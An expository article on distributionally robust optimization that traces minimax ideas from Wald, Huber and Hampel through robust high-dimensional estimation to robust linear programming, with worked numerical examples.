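# Distributionally Robust Optimization and Minimax Robustness: From Robust Statistics to Machine Learning

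## Choosing against the worst distribution: the basic idea

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the exact probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. The decision maker specifies a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, and picks the decision whose average cost is lowest under the worst distribution in the set. The idea developed in statistics, operations research and control theory and later entered machine learning, where the decision is a trained model and the cost is its error. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) name Herbert Scarf's 1958 inventory study as the pioneering example. They also connect the method with Peter Huber's work on contaminated data (1964) and with Soyster's 1973 proposal to guard against the worst value of an unknown quantity. The statistician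 Abraham Wald had already worked out the general theory of choosing against an unknown distribution between 1939 and 1950.

### Loss, risk and the trouble with a single estimate

A factory manager must decide whether to service a machine before the busy season. Service costs 20 and rules out a breakdown. If she skips it, a breakdown costs 100 and a season without one costs nothing. The *loss* ℓ(x, z) is the cost of decision x when the outcome is z. The *risk* E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] is the expected loss under a given distribution P, where Z is the random outcome. If an unserviced machine breaks down with probability p, skipping service has a risk of 100p and servicing the machine has a risk of 20, so skipping is better when p is below 0.20.

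The manager does not know p. Suppose her records cover 20 seasons of similar machines, with two breakdowns. The usual approach is to treat the observed frequency, 0.10, as the true p. The risk of skipping is then 10, which determines her choice. This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which chooses the x that minimizes the average of ℓ(x, z) over the recorded cases. Ordinary training of a machine learning model works the same way, with the model's parameters as x and the training examples as the recorded cases.

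The estimate can mislead her through bad luck in the sample. If the true breakdown rate were 0.25, twenty records would still show two or fewer breakdowns about 9% of the time, and skipping would cost 25 on average. The estimate can also mislead her because the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of cases that a decision or model meets in use, differs from the one that produced the data. For example, the machine may have moved to a dustier hall. More records from the old hall would reduce the sampling error but would not show how the dust affects breakdowns. Delage (2011), in *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, lists a further pitfall: an expert may rightly expect that an event could happen but have no basis for giving it a probability.

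Optimization makes sampling error worse, because the decision with the lowest estimated risk is often one whose estimate is too low. Suppose ten decisions all have a true risk of 10, and each estimate independently comes out at 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the ten is 8 unless all ten come out at 12, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The chosen decision therefore nearly always has an estimated risk of 8 and a true risk of 10. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the same effect has other names in other fields, such as overfitting in machine learning.

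### Wald's game against nature

Wald treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one problem, choosing an action whose loss depends on an unknown distribution. His 1939 paper already defined loss, risk and minimax rules, according to MacTutor's biographical entry *Abraham Wald*. In the theory Wald (1942) set out in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, the statistician first fixes the loss for every possible mistake, a choice that he thought belonged to neither mathematics nor statistics. She then looks for a decision function, a rule that assigns an action to every sample she might observe. A rule's risk depends on the distribution, so she has to compare two rules under every possible distribution. If one rule's risk is never higher than another's and is lower under some distribution, she can discard the other rule. Wald thought that scarcely anyone could argue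 with this step, but it usually leaves many rules to choose from.

One way to choose among the survivors is to average each rule's risk over the possible distributions, using a *prior*, a set of weights for how credible each distribution seemed before the data came in. Wald found this very reasonable where such weights exist, but he doubted that anyone could construct them meaningfully. He therefore defined the "best" rule as the one whose largest risk is smallest. This is the *minimax* criterion. With R(x, P) for the risk of decision x under distribution P, a minimax decision attains

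min over x of max over P of R(x, P).

Game theory supplied another way to read the formula. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book analyzed two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945) made the statistician one player and nature the other. She picks x, nature picks P, and she incurs the risk R(x, P). *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of the period, makes clear that Wald argued only that, because the statistician does not know nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" for her to act as if nature wanted to maximize her risk. He did not think of nature as malicious. Giocoli rightly calls this defense timid. Wald cared at least as much about the theorems he could get by treating the problem as a game.

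A small example has most of the theory in it. Suppose only two distributions are possible, P1 and P2, and only two actions.

| Action | Risk under P1 | Risk under P2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 |

A decision maker who must choose a single action takes B, since its worst case is 5. She can lower this worst-case risk by tossing a weighted coin to choose between A and B. If she chooses A with probability t, her risk is 5 − 4t under P1 and 2 + 7t under P2. As t grows, the risk under P1 falls and the risk under P2 rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. They are equal at t = 3/11, where the risk is 43/11, about 3.91, under both distributions.

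Now take nature's side. If nature plays P2 with probability q, action A costs 1 + 8q and action B costs 5 − 3q. The two are equal at q = 4/11, and both then cost 43/11. Against that mixture the decision maker cannot get below 43/11 by any means, and her own coin guarantees that she never pays more than 43/11 on average. So neither player has anything to gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair is a *saddle point*: a decision x\* and a distribution P\* with

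R(x\*, P) ≤ R(x\*, P\*) ≤ R(x, P\*) for every x and every P.

The distribution P\* in the pair is the *least favorable distribution*, the one whose best response has the highest risk. Here it is the mixture of 7/11 P1 and 4/11 P2. Adding mixtures to the set of possible distributions does not raise the worst-case risk, because the risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the risks under P1 and P2 and cannot exceed the larger of them.

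Saddle points do not always exist. Without the coin, the decision maker's best guarantee in the table is 5, but it would be 2 if they saw nature's choice first. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomizing closes this gap in every finite game. Later theorems extend the result to infinitely many decisions and distributions, provided, roughly, that both sets are convex, one of them is compact and the risk is convex in x. In that convex case the coin is unnecessary, since the average of several decisions does at least as well as a random pick among them. When a saddle point exists, one can first find the least favorable distribution and then look for a minimax decision among the best responses to it. Huber found his robust estimator this way.

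The decision maker in the example pays 43/11 under either distribution. Wald considered this constancy one of the main attractions of minimax rules, because the user knows the exact risk whatever the true distribution is. But a constant risk can be higher than another rule's risk in many cases. Suppose we want to estimate a coin's probability of heads, p, from 100 tosses, with squared error as the loss. Most people would use the share of heads, X/100. Its risk is p(1 − p)/100, which reaches 0.0025 for a fair coin. The minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110, and its risk is about 0.0021 for every p. It lowers the worst-case risk by pulling every estimate toward one half, but its risk is higher than that of X/100 whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. It is also exactly the estimate of someone whose prior is concentrated around one half, where p is hardest to estimate. More generally,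 Giocoli reports from Wald's 1950 book that a minimax solution is the best response to some prior under fairly general conditions.

### Three problems side by side

DRO takes Wald's formula and restricts nature to a stated set. It sits between two other ways of writing a decision problem.

| Problem | Formula | What the decision maker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | min over x of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] | one distribution P |
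| Robust | min over x of max over z in 𝒵 of ℓ(x, z) | an uncertainty set 𝒵 |
| Distributionally robust | min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] | an ambiguity set 𝒫 |

An *uncertainty set* contains possible values of the unknown quantity, with no probabilities attached, while an *ambiguity set* contains probability distributions over those values. For the factory manager, the uncertainty set is "breakdown" and "no breakdown". Under robust optimization, she compares the service cost of 20 with the breakdown cost of 100 and pays for the service, and she would do the same if machines broke down once a century. Suppose instead that she is confident the breakdown probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Her ambiguity set then contains one distribution for each probability in that range. The highest expected cost of skipping the service is 15, so she skips it. If she raises the upper limit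 to 0.25, that cost becomes 25 and she pays for the service.

The stochastic and robust problems are the two extremes of the DRO problem. DRO reduces to the stochastic problem when the ambiguity set contains a single distribution, and to the robust problem when it contains every distribution on 𝒵, because the worst distribution then puts all its probability on the worst value. Kuhn and colleagues present DRO as an answer to the complaints that stochastic programs need a distribution nobody knows precisely and that robust programs can be too conservative because they treat every value in 𝒵 alike.

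### Why anyone would accept the criterion

Part of the case comes from how people choose. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people make deliberate, orderly choices that are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. In the version with two urns, urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the color named. People tend to be indifferent between the colors within each urn, but to prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. Let b be the probability of drawing black from urn B. Preferring to bet on black from A implies that b is below one half, and preferring to bet on red from A implies that b is above one half, so no value of b is consistent with both preferences.

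In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed that the person has too little information about urn B to form a single prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If b could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility equals money, either bet on urn B is worth $30 and either bet on urn A is worth $50.

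They backed this with a theorem. The standard theory of expected utility has an independence axiom, by which mixing two equally good bets cannot produce a better one. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on red from urn B wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $30. To make room for such hedging, Gilboa and Schmeidler required independence only for mixtures with an option whose payoff is the same in every state, and they added an axiom of uncertainty aversion: a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Together with ordinary conditions of consistency and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of priors such that the person ranks every option f by

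min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

This is *maxmin expected utility*. With the sign reversed, it is the DRO objective, and Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves connected it to Wald. Their theorem, published in final form in 1989, is the usual philosophical foundation for DRO, though a limited one. It shows that one can be cautious in this way without incoherence, but it doesn't determine the right set C or require anyone to be averse to uncertainty. The economist Klaus Nehring agrees with critics that ambiguity aversion doesn't make Ellsberg's choices rational, and argues that the rational aim under ambiguity is robustness.

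Bayesians have a more basic objection, which is that minimax gives the worst case full weight however unlikely it is. In the table above, someone who gives P2 a probability of 1% has an expected loss of 1.08 with action A and 4.97 with action B, yet minimax without the coin picks B. In *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1958) defended the view that probabilities can measure all uncertainties. Anyone who holds that view will think an analysis that stops at a set of distributions is unfinished, because it has not assigned probabilities to them.

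Savage also objected, more narrowly, to applying minimax to raw costs. In his review of Wald's book, which Giocoli recounts, he argued that this is absurdly pessimistic because some costs are unavoidable, and that the loss should count only the *regret*, the excess over the lowest cost possible in the true state. Using regret instead of risk can reverse a decision. Suppose the breakdown probability p lies between 0.05 and 0.25. Minimizing worst-case risk leads the manager to service the machine, because service costs 20 and skipping it has an expected cost of up to 25. Minimizing worst-case regret leads her to skip service, because skipping costs at most 5 more than the better choice (at p = 0.25), while service can cost 15 more (at p = 0.05). Standard DRO uses risk, so this criticism applies to it wherever some distributions in the set give a high expected cost for every decision.

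Likelihoods enter the worst-case criterion through the choice of ambiguity set, which answers the objection that the criterion ignores them. Someone who is sure that P2 has a probability of at most 10% should include only the mixtures with a weight of 0.10 or less on P2. Over that set, action A costs at most 1.8 and action B up to 5, so the criterion now picks A. She needs to supply one bound, whereas a Bayesian would need an exact probability. Savage himself allowed that minimax could suit a group whose members hold different opinions, as a compromise that conflicts as little as possible with any member's opinion. In that case, the set is the list of their opinions.

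That reply is fair, but it reintroduces judgment. Savage read minimax theory as an attempt to remove nearly all judgments except those of value, and he thought it had achieved only "the formal appearance of success". In DRO, the judgment of fact lies in choosing where the set ends. A distribution just inside the boundary can determine the decision by itself, while one just outside has no effect. For example, the factory manager skips the service if her range stops at 0.19 but pays for it if the range extends to 0.21.

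## Huber's contamination model and the minimax estimator

### Tukey's observation

Scientists who measure the same quantity many times usually average the results. The classical justification for averaging assumes that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, but in 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that even small departures from normality can undermine it. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey was apparently the first to recognize that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to departures that look negligible.

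Tukey's example revived a dispute about how to measure the spread of a set of errors. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended the mean absolute deviation. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient when errors are normal, so it needs fewer observations for the same precision. Tukey supposed that a small fraction ε of the errors come from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. According to Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, ε = 0.0018 is enough to make Eddington's measure the better one. At that level, about two errors per thousand come from the wider distribution, too few to detect in a sample of ordinary size.

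In the same model, the efficiency of the sample mean falls to about 70% when ε reaches 0.10, which is worse than the median. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 6% of the observations stays above about 95% efficiency for all ε from 0 to 0.10. Such values of ε are realistic. Hampel collected reports of gross errors, such as misread instruments and misplaced decimal points, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values are the rule. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12%.

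### The contamination model

In 1964 Huber turned Tukey's observation into a game against nature. Each observation is an unknown center θ plus an error, and the distribution of the errors belongs to the set

𝒫 = {(1 − ε)F₀ + εH : H any distribution}.

In the *contamination model*, an error comes from the assumed distribution F₀ with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution H otherwise. In DRO terms, the set 𝒫 of these mixtures is an ambiguity set with nominal distribution F₀ and radius ε, which the user has to choose. The statistician wants to estimate the center of F₀, so her estimator should limit the influence of observations whose errors come from H. A machine learning model should instead learn from such observations if similar cases will occur in deployment. In Huber's main result, F₀ is the standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative distribution function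 Φ.

He let the statistician choose among *M-estimators*. An M-estimator is the value T that minimizes the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over the observations, for some chosen function ρ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ = ρ′.

The *score function* ψ determines how strongly an observation influences the estimate T, based on the distance between them. If ρ(r) = r²/2, then ψ(r) = r, so the influence grows without limit as the distance increases, and T is the mean. If ρ(r) = |r|, every observation has an influence of the same magnitude, and T is the median. If ρ is the negative logarithm of a density, T is the maximum-likelihood estimate for that density, which is the origin of the M in "M-estimator".

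To compare score functions one needs their precision in large samples. Put θ = 0. When T is close to zero, Σψ(xᵢ − T) is approximately Σψ(xᵢ) − TΣψ′(xᵢ), so T is approximately Σψ(xᵢ)/Σψ′(xᵢ). If the errors have a symmetric distribution F, the numerator averages to zero, and the variance of T for n observations is about V/n with

V(ψ, F) = E_F[ψ²] / (E_F[ψ′])².

V is the *asymptotic variance*. For the mean, ψ′ is 1 and V is the variance of the errors. Clean standard normal data give V = 1. If 5% of the errors come from N(0, 100), a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, then V = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the mean needs about six times as many observations to be as precise as it is with clean data. V grows without limit as the variance of H increases.

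Huber used V as nature's payoff in a zero-sum game against the statistician. Because V is a ratio of expectations and not an expected loss, his game is closely related to the DRO formula rather than an instance of it. He also restricted nature to symmetric H, an assumption that later drew most of the criticism.

### Finding the saddle point

Suppose first that the statistician knows F and its density f. Integration by parts gives E_F[ψ′] = E_F[ψs], where s = −f′/f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of E_F[ψs] is at most E_F[ψ²] times E_F[s²], and therefore

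V(ψ, F) ≥ 1/I(F), where I(F) = E_F[(f′/f)²].

I(F) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely data from F can locate the center. The bound is an equality when ψ is proportional to s, the score function of maximum likelihood. If nature moved first, it would therefore pick the distribution in 𝒫 with the least Fisher information.

Nature can add probability but cannot remove any of the normal part, so its density must satisfy f ≥ (1 − ε)φ everywhere. Write u for the square root of f. The Fisher information is then 4∫(u′)²dx, and nature minimizes it subject to ∫u²dx = 1. Wherever the constraint does not bind, the calculus of variations requires u″ to be a constant multiple of u, and the solution that dies away in the tails is an exponential. The least favorable density thus has a normal middle and exponential tails:

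f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

The pieces join smoothly because the logarithm of φ has slope −k at the point k. The total probability must equal 1, and this fixes k:

1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k.

The maximum-likelihood score for f₀ is −f₀′/f₀, which equals x in the middle, k in the right tail and −k in the left. In other words, it is the mean's score function clipped at ±k:

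ψₖ(x) = max(−k, min(k, x)).

It remains to check that no contaminated distribution gives ψₖ a larger V than f₀ does. For any contamination H, the numerator of V is (1 − ε)E_Φ[ψₖ²] + εE_H[ψₖ²], where E_H[ψₖ²] is at most k². The denominator is [(1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1) + εH([−k, k])]², where H([−k, k]) is at least zero. Both bounds hold with equality when H puts all its mass outside [−k, k], as it does in f₀. The pair (ψₖ, f₀) is therefore a saddle point. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) gives the same theorem for any smooth, symmetric F₀ whose log-density is concave.

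Huber was surprised that the least favorable distribution has exponential tails, because he had expected much heavier ones. Wild contamination is easy to recognize, and a statistician who knew its distribution could discount it almost entirely. Contamination that could pass for ordinary error does more lasting damage because it is harder to discount.

For ε = 0.05 the equation gives k of about 1.40. The table shows the asymptotic variance of three estimators.

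| Estimator | Clean normal data | 5% from N(0, 100) | Worst symmetric 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5.95 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.26 |

With ε = 0.05, Huber's estimator has 5% more variance than the sample mean if the data are clean, but its variance never exceeds 1.26 under the contamination model. Raising ε to 0.10 lowers k to 1.14 and raises the worst-case variance to 1.49. With ε = 0.01, k is 1.95 and the worst-case variance is 1.07.

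If six measurements with ordinary errors of about one unit are −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 30, their mean is 5.05. Huber's estimate T, with k = 1.4, is the value at which the clipped differences between the measurements and T sum to zero. The last difference is clipped to 1.4 and the other five are unchanged, so 0.3 − 5T + 1.4 = 0 and T = 0.34. If the last value were 3,000, the mean would be about 500 and T would still be 0.34. This calculation assumes that the ordinary spread is known. In practice, one has to estimate it by a robust method and divide the differences by it before clipping.

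### Contamination on one side

Gross errors are often asymmetric. In *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (Huber, 2009), Huber called the assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" and contrary to the spirit of robustness. He had assumed symmetry because one-sided contamination creates a bias that stays the same as the sample grows, while the random error shrinks. In the limit of infinite data, only the bias would matter, and the median would be the best estimator.

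The median's worst case occurs when all the contamination lies on one side, say the right. The median is then the point b where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which for ε = 0.05 is 0.066. Huber proved that no translation-invariant estimator (one that shifts by a when every observation shifts by a) has a smaller worst-case bias. The proof, which Loh outlines, uses the density (1 − ε) max{φ(x), φ(x − 2b)}, which integrates to 1. This density could come from normal errors centered at 0 with contamination on the right, or from normal errors centered at 2b with contamination on the left. An estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be at least b away from one of the two centers.

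Huber's estimator with k = 1.40 has a worst-case bias of about 0.088. This hardly matters with 20 observations, when the standard deviation can reach 0.25, but the bias dominates with 1,000, when the standard deviation is at most about 0.035. Huber defended his 1964 theorem by arguing that random error usually matters more than bias at the sample sizes and contamination rates that arise in practice. His argument was reasonable for laboratory data in the 1960s but is much less so for a data set with a million rows.

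Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated how contamination affects the usual 95% confidence interval around a Huber estimate. For each setting, they drew 10,000 normal samples and replaced a fraction of the data with the value 4. With 10% contamination, the interval covered the true center 91% of the time for samples of size 20 but only 39% of the time for samples of size 200, because the larger samples gave shorter intervals around the wrong value.

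Several statisticians developed versions of the theory that do not assume symmetry. In *Robust Estimates of Location*, Jaeckel (1971) let the amount of asymmetry shrink as the sample grows, so that bias and random error stay comparable. He minimized the worst-case mean squared error and obtained a result analogous to Huber's. This approach suits moderate samples, but it excludes the case where a fixed fraction of a very large sample is contaminated on one side.

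Collins (1976), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter in the Presence of Asymmetry*, assumed that the errors are normal on an interval around the center and arbitrary outside it. He used score functions that return to zero, so distant observations do not affect the estimate. The estimate then converges to the true center even when all the outliers lie on one side. His optimal ψ is linear near zero, then declines along a hyperbolic tangent curve and is zero beyond a cutoff. Because such a ψ can give the estimating equation several solutions, Collins started the search from the median. Unlike Huber's model, this approach assumes that no contamination falls in the central interval.

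In 1968 Huber published an exact finite-sample theory that needs no symmetry. It fixes a tolerance a and minimizes the guaranteed bound on the probability of missing θ by more than a on either side. The solution is still an M-estimator with a clipped score, and k depends on ε and a but not on the sample size. Fraiman and colleagues instead minimized the length of confidence intervals that remain valid over the full contamination set. The best score function was almost indistinguishable from Huber's, but with a lower k. For 95% intervals and ε = 0.05, k was 1.16 with 20 observations and 0.55 with 500, which brings the estimator much closer to the median. Compared with the 1964 theorem, these criteria change the best k more than they change the clipped shape of the score.

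### Hampel's route to the same estimator

Frank Hampel took a different approach in his doctoral thesis of 1968. He asked how much one additional observation at x moves an estimate. If T(F) is the value that the estimator approaches on data from F, and Δₓ is the distribution with all its mass at x, the *influence function* is

IF(x; T, F) = the limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)]/t.

The influence function of an M-estimator at the normal distribution is ψ(x)/E_Φ[ψ′], so it is proportional to the score function ψ. Its largest absolute value is the *gross-error sensitivity* γ, which is infinite for the mean, about 1.67 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.40, and about 1.25 for the median, the lowest possible value.

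Hampel then looked for the M-estimator with the smallest variance on clean normal data among those with γ below a stated bound K. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* give a short proof that the solution is Huber's clipped score. With ψ scaled so that E_Φ[ψ(x)x] = 1, completing the square shows that minimizing E_Φ[ψ²] is the same as making ψ as close as possible, on average, to a certain straight line through the origin, subject to |ψ| ≤ K. The closest function follows the line until it reaches ±K and stays constant beyond that.

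The agreement is no accident. For a nondecreasing ψ, the worst-case variance over contamination of a standard normal distribution is

V(ψ, Φ)/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)².

With ε = 0.05 and k = 1.40, the first term is about 1.10 and the second about 0.15, which sum to the table's 1.26, up to rounding. Huber's criterion therefore adds a penalty on γ to the variance on clean data, whereas Hampel imposed an upper bound on γ.

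Statisticians still dispute whether Hampel's or Huber's problem is better justified. According to the lecture notes, Hampel's problem has a deep statistical meaning and Huber's is only elegant mathematics. Huber replied in 2009 that the influence function describes only infinitesimal contamination, and that some estimators with bounded influence at the normal distribution are still unstable close to it. Hampel's method has the practical advantage of extending to parametric models where nobody can solve the minimax problem.

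Hampel introduced the *breakdown point* to describe robustness to large amounts of contamination. It is the largest fraction of the data that can be replaced with arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, since a single bad value suffices, and just under one half for the median, the maximum for translation-invariant estimators. Huber's estimator matches the median when the spread is known, because it limits the pull of each observation to k, so a majority of good observations can always offset the bad ones. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point close to 50% was as foolish as using a procedure with one below 5%. He pointed to regression methods that reach a high breakdown point but become sensitive to small errors, such as rounding, in doing so.

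### Robust tests

Clipping also repairs the standard test between two hypotheses. To decide whether data come from P₀ or P₁, with densities p₀ and p₁, the classical test multiplies the ratios p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ) and favors P₁ when the product is large. As Huber (1965) showed in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, one factor close to zero or infinity can override all the others. He surrounded each hypothesis with a contamination set and replaced every ratio with

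max(c′, min(c″, p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ))).

The two limits come from a least favorable pair of distributions, one in each set, whose likelihood ratio is the clipped ratio. For any threshold, these distributions give the highest error probabilities their sets allow, so the test is minimax for both kinds of error. The contamination must be small enough that the two sets don't overlap, since otherwise some distribution would belong to both hypotheses.

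Suppose P₀ is N(0, 1), P₁ is N(1, 1) and ε is 0.05. The likelihood ratio of P₁ to P₀ for an observation x is e^(x − 1/2), and the clipping limits are about 0.39 and 2.59. Ten observations at 0 and one at 10 give an unclipped product of about 90, which favors P₁, because the observation at 10 alone contributes a factor of about 13,000. Clipping reduces that factor to about 2.59 and the product to about 0.017, which strongly favors P₀.

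Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found out how far this pattern extends. For a set of distributions, let w(A) be the highest probability that any member gives to the event A. For the contamination set around P, w(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty A, a special case of a formula that Buja gives for a wider family of neighborhoods. The function w is *2-alternating* if

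w(A ∪ B) + w(A ∩ B) ≤ w(A) + w(B) for all events A and B.

When both sets have this property and meet some technical conditions, a single pair of distributions represents them, and the minimax tests are the likelihood-ratio tests between those two distributions. A statistician can therefore find the pair once and use it for every sample size and threshold. Huber and Strassen also showed that the property is, in a certain sense, necessary, and that all the neighborhoods commonly used at the time had it.

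Huber did not explain how to set his test's threshold for a chosen rate of false rejections. Saha and Ramdas (2024) solved this problem in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* by using *e-values*, nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the contaminated null hypothesis. Their running statistic exceeds 20 with a probability of at most 5% under the null, even if the experimenter checks it after each observation and stops whenever she likes. The method also covers hypotheses that contain many distributions before contamination.

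### Many dimensions

The 1964 theorem concerns a single unknown number. In regression with p unknown coefficients and n observations, the classical theory carries over if p stays fixed while n grows. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, studied what happens when both grow and the ratio m = n/p stays constant. They assumed normally distributed predictors and contaminated noise in the responses. With I for the least Fisher information in the contamination set, the worst-case variance per coefficient of the best-tuned Huber estimator is

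1/(I − 1/m) if I × m is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

At ε = 0.05, I is about 0.80, so the worst-case variance is 1.26 with unlimited observations per coefficient, 1.68 with five and 3.38 with two. With two observations per coefficient, it rises to 13.9 at ε = 0.15 and becomes infinite at ε = 0.1924. A small simulation with 500 observations and 250 coefficients agreed with the theory. At ε = 0.05, moving the contamination from ±2 to ±100 raised the standard error only from 1.59 to 1.84. At ε = 0.1875, just short of breakdown, the same change raised it from 1.99 to 37.9. In one dimension, the worst-case variance of Huber's estimator stays finite for every ε below 1.

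A harder problem arises when whole data points are corrupt. Suppose the clean points come from a normal distribution in d dimensions with identity covariance, and an adversary inspects the sample and replaces a fraction ε of the points with arbitrary ones. This adversary, called *strong contamination*, is more powerful than the one in Huber's model, which can only add points without seeing the rest. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes a tradeoff between speed and accuracy that held until 2016. The median of each coordinate is fast to compute, but its error from contamination grows like ε√d. Tukey's generalization of the median picks the point that lies deepest in the data from every direction, and its error from contamination is of order ε in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard and impractical in even moderate dimensions. Huber complained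 in 1997 that existing methods could not handle a regression on a 2,000 by 50 matrix.

Contamination is hard to detect in high dimensions because bad points need not look unusual individually. With d = 10,000 and variance 1 in every direction, a typical clean point lies about 100 units from the center. If an adversary places 5% of the points at that same distance in one common direction, they shift the mean by 5 units, though none of them is unusually far out. They also raise the variance along that direction from 1 to about 476, which can reveal them.

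Two groups used this trace in 2016 to escape the dilemma: Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, and independently Lai, Rao and Vempala. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that nobody had previously known an efficient algorithm for robust mean estimation in high dimensions, even under natural assumptions about the clean data. The spectral version that Kamath presents works as follows:

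1. Compute the covariance matrix of the data and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to 1, return the mean.
3. Otherwise project the data onto that direction, remove or downweight the outliers along it, and start again.

The stopping rule is safe because a large clean sample is *stable*, meaning that every subset that leaves out only a small fraction of the points has nearly the right mean and covariance. Removing a few good points by mistake therefore does little harm. If a fraction ε of bad points shifts the mean by δ, it adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance in that direction, so a normal-looking variance rules out a large shift. With enough data, the remaining error is of order ε√log(1/ε), independent of d. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove the logarithmic factor, which is only about 1.7 at ε = 0.05.

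Recent work has extended these methods and identified their limits. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) treats data with heavier tails than the normal distribution. A multivariate trimmed mean attains the best possible rate for such data, but no one knows how to compute it in polynomial time. Simple schemes that reweight the data points are fast and accurate, even though the optimization problem is not convex. For linear regression, *RobustLDS* (2026) lists an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε with about d/ε² samples when the predictors are standard normal. In the general problem, algorithms that access the data only through averages need on the order of d² samples even to reach the larger error of √ε.

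Kamath notes that not knowing ε makes little difference to estimating a mean. It matters more for stating how accurate the estimate is, since the width of an honest confidence set depends on how much contamination there might be. In 2026, Luo and Gao worked out how much wider the set must be in one dimension when ε is unknown, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) began the systematic study of the same question in high dimensions.

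Under Huber's model with a fixed ε, no algorithm can identify the true mean, even with unlimited data, for the same reason that the median's bias of 0.066 is unavoidable in one dimension. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, therefore calls the model quite pessimistic. Milder assumptions about the contaminating distribution allow better estimates in some settings, but according to the review, little is known about them in high dimensions. One such assumption arises with missing data, and *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for that case with error close to the best possible.

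## Robust optimization: guarding against every value in a set

In Huber's problem, bad data make an estimate less accurate, but in planning and engineering a slightly wrong number can make a plan impossible to carry out. Robust optimization guards against this by requiring the plan to work for every value in an uncertainty set.

The method developed from work on linear programs. A *linear program* is the problem of choosing numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to minimize a total cost c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, subject to a list of constraints. Each constraint requires a weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, written aᵀx, to be at most some limit b.

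Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, give the example of a drug company with a budget of $100,000. It can extract the active agent from either of two raw materials. The first costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, so a gram costs $10,000. The second costs $199.90 per kilogram and contains 0.02 grams, so a gram costs $9,995. If these contents are exact, the company does best by buying only the second material, for a profit of about $8,820. But the content varies by up to 0.5% in the first material and up to 2% in the second. If the second material contains 2% less of the agent, the company makes 2% less of the drug, and its profit falls by more than a fifth, to about $6,900. In the worst case, a gram costs about $10,050 from the first material and $10,199 from the second. Under the robust plan, the company buys only the first material and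 is guaranteed a profit of about $8,295.

The general form of this calculation is the *robust counterpart* of a linear program. Let A hold the coefficients of all the constraints, one row for each, and let 𝒰 be the uncertainty set for the data (c, A, b). The robust counterpart is

min over x of [max over (c, A, b) in 𝒰 of cᵀx], subject to Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in 𝒰.

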